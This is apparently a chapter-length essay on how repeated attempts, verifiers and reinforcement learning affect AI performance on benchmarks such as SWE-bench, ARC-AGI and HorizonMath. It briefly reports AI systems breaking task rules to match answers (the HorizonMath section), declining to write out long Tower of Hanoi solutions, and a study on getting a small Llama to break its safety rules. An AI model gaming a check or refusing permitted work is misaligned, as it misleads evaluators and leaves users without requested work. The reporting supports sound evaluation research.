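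*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, but with at most 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where a model must repair real software faults so that the project's unit tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time repaired 43% with one. Extra attempts could also be cheaper. Using the same supporting software, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

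Some of the largest relative gains came from weak models. Gemma-2B, with about 2 billion weights, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems on the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of these problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training text contained too little code.

### Why the gains come slowly

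Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a power law, which one can write as

−log(coverage) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the test. When coverage is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides that share by about the same factor. On SWE-bench Lite, going from 1 attempt to 250 reduced the left side from 1.84 to 0.58. If the law passed exactly through those two points, another 250-fold increase, to 62,500 attempts per fault, would raise coverage only to 83%.

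This is odd, because the formula for a single problem predicts much faster progress. A model with a 50% chance per attempt has only a 1 in 512 chance of failing nine times in a row. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the failure rate on each individual problem does fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average, because the problems in a test vary widely in difficulty.

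Suppose the chance of success per attempt, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems of a test. The expected share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. The model solves the easy problems almost immediately, so nearly all the later attempts go to problems with a very low p, and coverage rises only as fast as the model solves them. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b only if the number of problems near p = 0 itself follows a power law, with exponent b − 1. They also explained an exception, in which success at getting one small Llama model to break its safety rules rose faster than any power law because none of the prompts were very hard.

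A slow, steady rise in coverage is therefore weak evidence about how a model solves problems, because the rise depends so much on which problems the test includes. The success rates on individual problems are more informative, and they are also useful for forecasting. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues could estimate the exponent from the spread of those rates with roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computation than by fitting a line to the averages.

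### Picking out the right answer

Coverage assumes a perfect verifier. Brown and colleagues also tested performance without one, on mathematics problems where the model had to choose a single final answer. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% with the best of three ways of choosing an answer, which were a majority vote, a separate model trained to score answers, and a vote weighted by those scores. A majority vote can't find a correct answer that turns up in 1% of attempts if a wrong answer turns up more often, however many attempts there are.

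A model that could recognise its own good answers would do much better. At least on easy problems, its reasoning seems to contain the information it would need to do this. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led Llama to correct answers in school mathematics and judged over 90% of them sound.

An imperfect verifier can accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the verifier accepts all correct answers but also 1% of the wrong ones, it will accept about ten wrong answers for each right one. More attempts don't change this ratio. Software tests are stricter than a vote but still have faults. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In the programming contest set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the set listed as correct.

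This is one reason mathematicians' use of Lean matters so much for repeated attempts, including those by the large groups of agents behind some of the proofs of 2026. With a proof-checker, a correct proof found once in a million attempts is as usable as one found on the first, provided someone can pay for all the attempts.

### From 8,000 programs to six samples

Chollet's ARC puzzles come with a fairly good verifier. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program that produces the correct second grid for every example pair has probably found the rule.

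In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He took the 12 most promising, showed the model their outputs, and had it write about 3,000 revised versions. He chose answers by a vote among the programs that got the examples right, with three guesses allowed. The method solved 50% of a sample of public test puzzles, compared with a previous best of 34% on a similarly difficult set.

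Without revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. Revision raised the score from 37% to 50%. According to Greenblatt's fitted curves, reaching 50% without revision would have taken 100,000 programs with the best prompt and 1.5 million with the simplest. Careful prompting and one round of feedback therefore matched what the simplest prompt would have achieved with about 180 times as many attempts.

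Greenblatt argued that GPT-4o must have learned something about each puzzle from its examples, since picking the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work. His argument depends on whether ARC puzzles require learning, and he acknowledged the concern that a solver might solve them by brute force in a small language designed for grids. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) states that simple enumeration had reached up to 50% years earlier, so the score alone doesn't show good judgement. The number of candidates is better evidence, because almost no Python programs have anything to do with coloured grids, and GPT-4o often needed only a few thousand to find one that worked.

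ARC Prize, which runs the contest for these puzzles, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024 using two different sample counts per puzzle.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 unpublished puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both columns, so the extra money paid for more samples rather than longer ones. Taking about 170 times as many samples roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

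ARC Prize thought the scores were not "just the result of applying brute force compute", because no amount of computing would have brought GPT-4 to this level. Greenblatt's estimates support this: his method with GPT-4o would have needed about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%, though on a different set of puzzles. But o3's six samples were long, and much of the trial and error may have moved from separate attempts into the chains of thought. ARC Prize, which had no inside knowledge of the design, guessed that o3 searched among possible chains with another model judging them, and compared this with AlphaZero's tree search.

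OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing power per question. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. We can't tell how much of the difference in scores came from training on similar puzzles, from the number of samples, or from the model itself.

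ARC Prize had earlier noted, about OpenAI's o1, that accuracy should keep rising with the logarithm of computing power as long as an outside verifier can recognise the answer. Later contestants mostly relied on feedback. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) described the defining theme of that year as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle. Greenblatt's revision step did something similar, but only once. The best entry of 2025 solved 24% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed 85% and that the best had reached 91.25%.

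### When the answer is a search program

Software can also make the repeated attempts. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, as in FunSearch, a language model improves programs that other software scores, but AlphaEvolve works on a wider range of problems. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* that mathematicians including Tao applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, and that it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved on several.

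One of AlphaEvolve's records was on a version of the Kakeya problem. The goal is to slide 128 very thin triangles, each with a slightly different slope, up or down so that together they cover as little area as possible. The best published arrangement covered 0.1192, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to 0.1148. Wang and colleagues then included the problem in HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, all but ten of them unsolved, whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reduced the area to 0.1091 on its first attempt.

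GPT-5.4 Pro's answer was a Python program that searches for a good arrangement. The program improves five starting patterns and picks the best. It then tests 972 shifts, moving triangles in groups that shrink from 64 to one, and keeps a shift only if the estimated area gets smaller. Even if each triangle had only two possible positions, there would be more than 10^38 arrangements, so the choice of starting patterns and groups ruled out nearly all the bad ones. Counting attempts would classify this as a single success by learned inference, even though the program runs a search guided by the model's choices. Wang and colleagues had meant to leave out problems that standard numerical optimisation could solve, which suggests that it is hard to predict what a well-designed search can do.

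Other answers in HorizonMath needed no such program, including GPT-5.4 Pro's exact formula for an integral from physics. The prompt gave at most five significant figures of the integral's value, to discourage models from fitting a formula to the digits, and the formula agreed with the true value to 140 digits. Wang and colleagues give a short derivation from known identities, so a model could reach the formula by ordinary steps, but the answer doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 Pro did.

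GPT-5.6 Sol Max had the best score, solving 13 problems, or 11.5%. People had already solved seven of them. The other six were new results, including the three that GPT-5.4 Pro had found. These scores are for single attempts, except that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Pro a second try on problems it had already solved. They therefore don't measure how many problems the models would solve in a thousand attempts.

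The selection problem came up here too. GPT-5.4 Pro produced 43 answers that matched the right number but broke the rules, which forbade replacing a formula with methods such as numerical integration. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, produced 50 such answers. The scores would have been several times higher without a second check, by another language model.

Failed attempts were also longer than successful ones for the models Wang and colleagues compared. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82,400 tokens when it failed and 43,800 when it succeeded. In the open models, whose chains of thought are visible, planning and checking made up a larger share of successful chains, and exploring made up a larger share of failed ones. ARC Prize similarly found that o3 was less accurate on the puzzles that took it longest. Hard problems probably cause both the length and the failure, so these comparisons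 don't show that exploring is harmful. They are consistent with models going fairly directly to the answers they can find and searching more when they can no longer judge what to try.

### Does reinforcement learning only save attempts?

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one attempt in 100 to nine in ten. The model may have gained a new ability, or it may just need fewer attempts to solve a problem it could already solve. To find out which, researchers give many attempts to both a reasoning model and its base model, the version trained to predict text but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. If the training added new abilities, the reasoning model should still solve more problems than the base model.

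Suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 10 | 10% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The curves cross at about 160 attempts. The trained model is far better to use, especially without a verifier, because its first answer is usually right, while the base model's is almost always wrong. But the base model can solve 20 problems that the trained one can't.

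*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained on checkable answers. In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained versions did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

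In a more controlled experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 competition problems and, during training, tested it on both those problems and 821 others.

| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
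| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps helped almost as much on new problems as on practised ones, so the model had learned something general about where to look for solutions. After that, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the practised problems but only 3 on the new ones, while coverage of the new problems fell by more than 4. By then, the model was mostly learning about particular problems and trying a narrower range of approaches on others.

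Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models find solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. As a second kind of evidence, they reported that on two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about as much probability as its own more typical ones. This suggests that the base model could have written those solutions, though two problems are a very small sample.

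The way the training works helps to explain the result. GRPO, the method used in most of these experiments, has the model attempt a problem several times and gives each attempt a score of

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all the attempts are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts per problem, as in the experiment above, a solution with a 1% chance turns up in only 7.7% of groups. With 32, it turns up in 27.5%. Yue and colleagues did get slightly better coverage with 32, though the base model still overtook the trained one.

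Their conclusion is broader than some of their numbers support. When they compared six training methods after similarly short training, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's coverage of the new problems at 256 attempts, and all six did on an easier standard test. The differences were a handful of problems in either direction. A fairer summary would be that this training greatly improved the first attempt, left coverage about the same at first, and reduced coverage as training continued.

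Yue and colleagues also showed that coverage can be extended by another kind of training, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts they tried. This makes the main result more convincing because it shows that the test can detect new abilities. It also means a company can use reinforcement learning to make one model's solutions reliable, then use those solutions to train another model that may never have found them by itself.

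### Lucky answers and longer training

With enough attempts, a model can get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for this test. In 2025 Wen and colleagues objected to pass@k for this reason, and proposed counting an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct.

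Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They removed 12 AIME problems on which the model could sometimes guess the answer without any working, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Of the seven that the base model had solved, they found sound reasoning for five and none for one, and they couldn't decide about the other. The trained model had sound reasoning for four of six.

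One of the base model's solutions, printed as correct, shows how hard this is to judge. The question gives the numbers of people in a town who own various things and asks how many own all four. The model sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. A reader might credit the model for the method or fail it for the arithmetic, and when only a few problems are left to compare, such decisions can change the result.

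The base models also caught up in programming, where guessing can't explain the results because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. Of the 50 programming problems whose outcomes the team lists, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

The other main objection is that the training was too short and too narrow. Nvidia's ProRL project argued in 2025 that much longer reinforcement learning, on more varied tasks, takes a model beyond its base. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, longer training reduced coverage, but the model kept practising the same 2,000 problems. They leave open whether training on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a planned order, called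 a curriculum, can overtake it. This is plausible because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Practice on easier problems may raise its chance of solving the hard one from zero to 1%, and training can then reinforce the rare successes.

### What would count as a new ability?

The claim that a base model could already solve a problem is weak without a number of attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write every correct solution. They therefore restrict their claim to numbers of attempts that people can afford, so the boundary between a new ability and a more efficient old one depends partly on the price of computing.

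A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have some chance of solving it. If it fails 256 times out of 256, its chance per attempt could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 failures, the limit is about 0.03%. Some problems that training seemed to put out of reach may therefore only have become less likely to be solved, and some abilities that seemed new may have existed before training at a low success rate.

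Problem length matters more. In the earlier example of a 30-step proof, a solver that succeeds in 1% of attempts picks the right move about 86% of the time, and one that succeeds in 90% of attempts picks it 99.6% of the time. At that length, the second solver only saves attempts, since the first would succeed in about 100. If each solver stayed as accurate per move on a 300-step proof, the second would succeed in 35% of attempts, while the first would need about 10^20 attempts, more than anyone could run. An improvement that only saves attempts on short problems can therefore make long ones solvable in practice.

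This holds only if training improves a model's judgement at each step and that improvement carries over to unfamiliar problems. If training mostly teaches the model to recognise the type of problem and recall a suitable method, a proof ten times longer will contain moves it has never practised. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the first 150 training steps look more like improved judgement, and the later ones look more like learning to recognise problems and recall methods.

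A stricter test would train a model on short problems, then give it longer ones that its base model had failed to solve in, say, 10,000 attempts each. The longer problems would have to be absent from the training text and require more steps, not just more arithmetic of the same kind. If the trained model solved many of them in a few attempts, with reasoning that a proof-checker accepted, it would be hard to argue that training had only saved attempts. Testing only short problems would miss this gain, because the base model can make up for poor judgement on those with a few hundred tries.

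## Do failures on altered and enlarged puzzles show that models do not reason?

Sceptics argue that if a model solves a problem but fails when the names, numbers or size change, it never had a general method. This argument holds only if a solver with the method would pass the altered test, but people who know a method still misread questions, lose their place and give up. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) describe this distinction with two terms from cognitive science. Performance is how well someone does on a test, and competence is the general ability the test is meant to measure.

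### New numbers and irrelevant facts

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics questions that need only basic arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 times, and tested 25 models on the resulting questions. It also included harder versions. For example, one template asks for the price of a 60-minute call at 60 cents a minute, falling to 50 cents after ten minutes. The hardest version adds another price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. Another set of questions adds a fact that doesn't affect the answer.

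| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | One irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training text and not reasoning formally. The results from changing names and numbers are weak evidence for this, since the changes made little difference to the stronger models. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets of 100 questions differed by more than 12 points, which the researchers would not expect from a pupil who understood the mathematics. But the scores of a pupil who understood it fully and made careless slips on a fifth of the questions would vary at least as much. The researchers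 also accept that their results are not statistically significant under a test that some critics consider more suitable.

Gemma2-9B did much worse with the added conditions, but o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did about as well with them as without, as we would expect from a solver with a general method.

The effect of adding irrelevant facts is better evidence for the sceptics, because it lowered the score of every model in the table. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. In another, o1-preview applied last year's lower prices to a purchase made now. Some models still made such mistakes when the prompt included eight correctly solved variants of the same question.

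However, a few of the questions are less clear, so mistakes on them are easier to excuse than the one about the kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and o1-preview left out the donated items. School questions rarely contain useless information, so a solver may learn to assume that every number matters. Such a solver misreads the question but may still derive its answer correctly from that misreading.

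### Questions from the training text

Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on typical variants. One explanation is contamination, meaning that test questions appeared in a model's training text. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, noticed a similar sign in results on the AIME mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, while the models did worse, perhaps because they had trained on some of the older problems. AIME has so few problems each year that this evidence is suggestive at best.

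Contamination makes a high score on the original questions less impressive, but it also weakens the argument that a lower score on altered questions shows a lack of reasoning. If a model has memorised some of the answers, its original score is too high, and the fall on the variants may only reveal its real level. That level can still be fairly good. Gemma2-9B solved 79% of the variants, whose answers it could not have memorised from GSM8K.

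### Eight disks and 255 moves

Another way to alter a puzzle is to make it bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this and three other puzzles. They analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

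Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near the point of failure they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can reason.

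*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, found faults in the tests. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens a move, listing them would take roughly five times the token limit. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team had scored the models as failing. The team has since dropped these cases and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

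This doesn't settle the dispute, because eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they ran out of space. He says they chose to stop, and cites one that wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Sean Goedecke, quoted in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, saw the same thing in his own tests: models decided early on that hundreds of steps were too many and refused to start. This would also explain the shorter chains of thought, but it can't explain attempts in which a model wrote out a long list of moves and made an illegal one partway through.

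Small slips could explain many of those failures. Suppose a model uses the correct method but gets each move right only 99% of the time. It would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and about 1 in 30,000 ten-disk puzzles. This looks like a sudden collapse, but only the length of the task has changed. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, which makes 22 correct moves before trying to put disk 5 on disk 3. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake either, and we wouldn't conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle.

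Shojaee and colleagues replied that random slips are not the main cause of the failures. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks when they made it always pick its most probable token, but it solved 18.2% of those puzzles with the usual randomness. This rules out bad luck in picking tokens, but a model's most probable move can also be wrong. The models also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included the solution method. The team found this especially troubling, since following a method should be easier than discovering one. But the result suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure, and it is weak evidence about whether they could have worked the procedure out.

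Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models can state the method when they don't have to write out all 32,767 moves. But they may have recalled the method rather than worked it out, because, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, programs for these puzzles are probably in the training text.

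River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two takes only 11 crossings to solve, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule after about four, so neither the token limit nor a tendency to cut long answers short can explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle, which would mean that the models relied more on familiarity than on a general ability to plan. The failure is at least as hard to reconcile with the view that models use brute force. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, can be in at most 2^7 = 128 arrangements, and a simple program that tried every crossing would find the answer at once, so the model wasn't searching systematically.

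All of these models are now old. Bubeck gave no figures for his claim that the problem disappeared with GPT-5.5, and he told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The 2025 retests can't be used to check his claim because they tested older models. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), for example, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. Kambhampati thinks that the Apple team found an "inference horizon", the number of steps that a model's training equips it to follow, and that newer models have extended it, probably without learning the algorithm. One could test this by measuring mistakes per move. A model that has learned the algorithm should have about the same low error rate with 12 disks as with eight, while a model that only has a longer horizon should do well up to some size and then get much worse.

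Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose lab got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also pass a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for this using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle is built around one simple idea, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved only 25% of them. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% when it received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. People working from pictures solved 73% on their first attempt.

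The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly, but its rule was to find the rarest colours and choose the one with the second-lowest number.

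When o3 could run Python code, it solved 76% of the puzzles, but about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's. The figure for people is less certain, because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers. The models may not have used the rules they stated, though the rule matched the grid the model produced in over 90% of the cases the team examined.

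These shortcuts are good evidence that o3 often misses the idea a person would see, and so might fail on a new puzzle built around the same idea. They are weaker evidence that it wasn't reasoning. A rule that fits every example is a legitimate inference from them, and Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect. People might also use the colour numbers if they saw only numbers, but nobody has tested this.

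When the models received pictures, the scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. With Python tools, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini solved 6% and stated the rule for 24%. The models often struggled to read the size of the grid from an image, so many of their failures came from errors in vision or execution after they had found the rule.

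ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on it. For this reason, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They gave each puzzle ten test grids instead of the usual few. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model they tried, got 63.5% of the grids right. It did better on puzzles about finding the centre (83%) than on counting puzzles (33%).

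Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles, which Mondorf and colleagues take as a sign of inconsistency. But a solver that knew the right rule for every puzzle and applied it correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right on only 35%. If Qwen's successes had been scattered at random, it would have got all ten right on about 1%. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a model lacks the rule or has it and makes mistakes.

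The team also found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns inside the models even when their rules and scenes were very different. The patterns matched the designers' broader concepts, such as "inside and outside", much less closely. So the models seem to form abstractions that carry over between puzzles, but not always the ones the designers had in mind.

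### Unfamiliar games

The strongest current models do very well on new puzzles, including those of ARC-AGI-2. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions a player needs for each level relative to the number people need, so a system can't get a high score by trying everything. The figures below are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

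| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (updated) | October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

The best early score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, according to R&D World. Within six months it was clear that language models could learn an unfamiliar game, so the low score had not proved that they couldn't. People also make mistakes on such tests, averaging 64% on a public set of the original ARC puzzles, a figure cited by Beger and colleagues.

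Some of the improvement came from changes to the test's software. The harness, which connects a model to the game, originally let a model keep only the notes it chose to write between moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning.

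Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats this as a reason to discount the higher figure. His warning about comparing scores from different harnesses is fair, but the extra software mainly gave Astra access to its own earlier work. Chollet told The Decoder that he accepts general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. The 62.7% is still informative because it measures how well Astra manages with only its own notes, but it would be a mistake to read the missing 37 points as games that Astra couldn't work out.

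Running models on the games is expensive. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817. It covered only some of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games, so it cost more than $139 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. Static puzzles can be much cheaper. The best ARC-AGI-2 entry in the 2025 contest cost about 20 cents a puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues, though it failed most of them. Faisal reports that the best entry in the 2026 contest, whose winning programs run offline, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

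Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, was impressed that Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games, recording where objects were and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he said the key question was how robust this ability is. One could test this the way Mirzadeh and colleagues tested arithmetic, by changing a game's colours, layout and size while keeping its rules.

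The number of actions Astra took is some evidence about whether it used brute force. At the highest reasoning setting, with its reasoning kept between moves, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need far more exploration than people, and says brute-force approaches still do. Astra therefore learned the games with very little trial and error on the board, but it may still have searched a lot before each move. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own search programs, including one for solving mazes. In the main test it had only its reasoning, which OpenAI keeps hidden, so ARC Prize could not count the moves it considered before making each one.

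## Were the counterexamples of mid-2026 found by brute force?

In ARC Prize's games, researchers could count the actions Astra took but not the ones it considered and rejected. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with four famous results from the summer of 2026. They can check the answers but haven't seen the models' full reasoning.

OpenAI announced the first counterexample, which solved the unit distance problem, on May 20. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a plane. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements that give a "polynomial improvement", meaning the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+c) for some fixed c above zero. Quanta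 Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that mathematicians had generally believed Erdős was right. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed on July 19. On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results, which an early version of Astra had found. One was the first non-sofic group. A group describes a set of symmetries mathematically, and it is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate its structure. SiliconANGLE explains that Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999 and that nobody had known since then whether non-sofic groups exist.

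Another August result concerned Ramsey numbers. Suppose we colour the link between every pair of N points with one of k colours. If N is large enough, three of the points must form a triangle of a single colour, and the Ramsey number is the smallest N for which this always happens. Astra proved that this number grows faster than any exponential function of k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

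### Why people suspect a lucky guess

A conjecture typically states that every object of some kind has a certain property, so one object without the property is enough to refute it. Wrong guesses waste only the time it takes to test them, and nobody has to explain where the right one came from. A counterexample can be correct without explaining anything, whereas a proof usually gives some idea of why its conclusion holds. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, said in Smithsonian Magazine that one can check the map, but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

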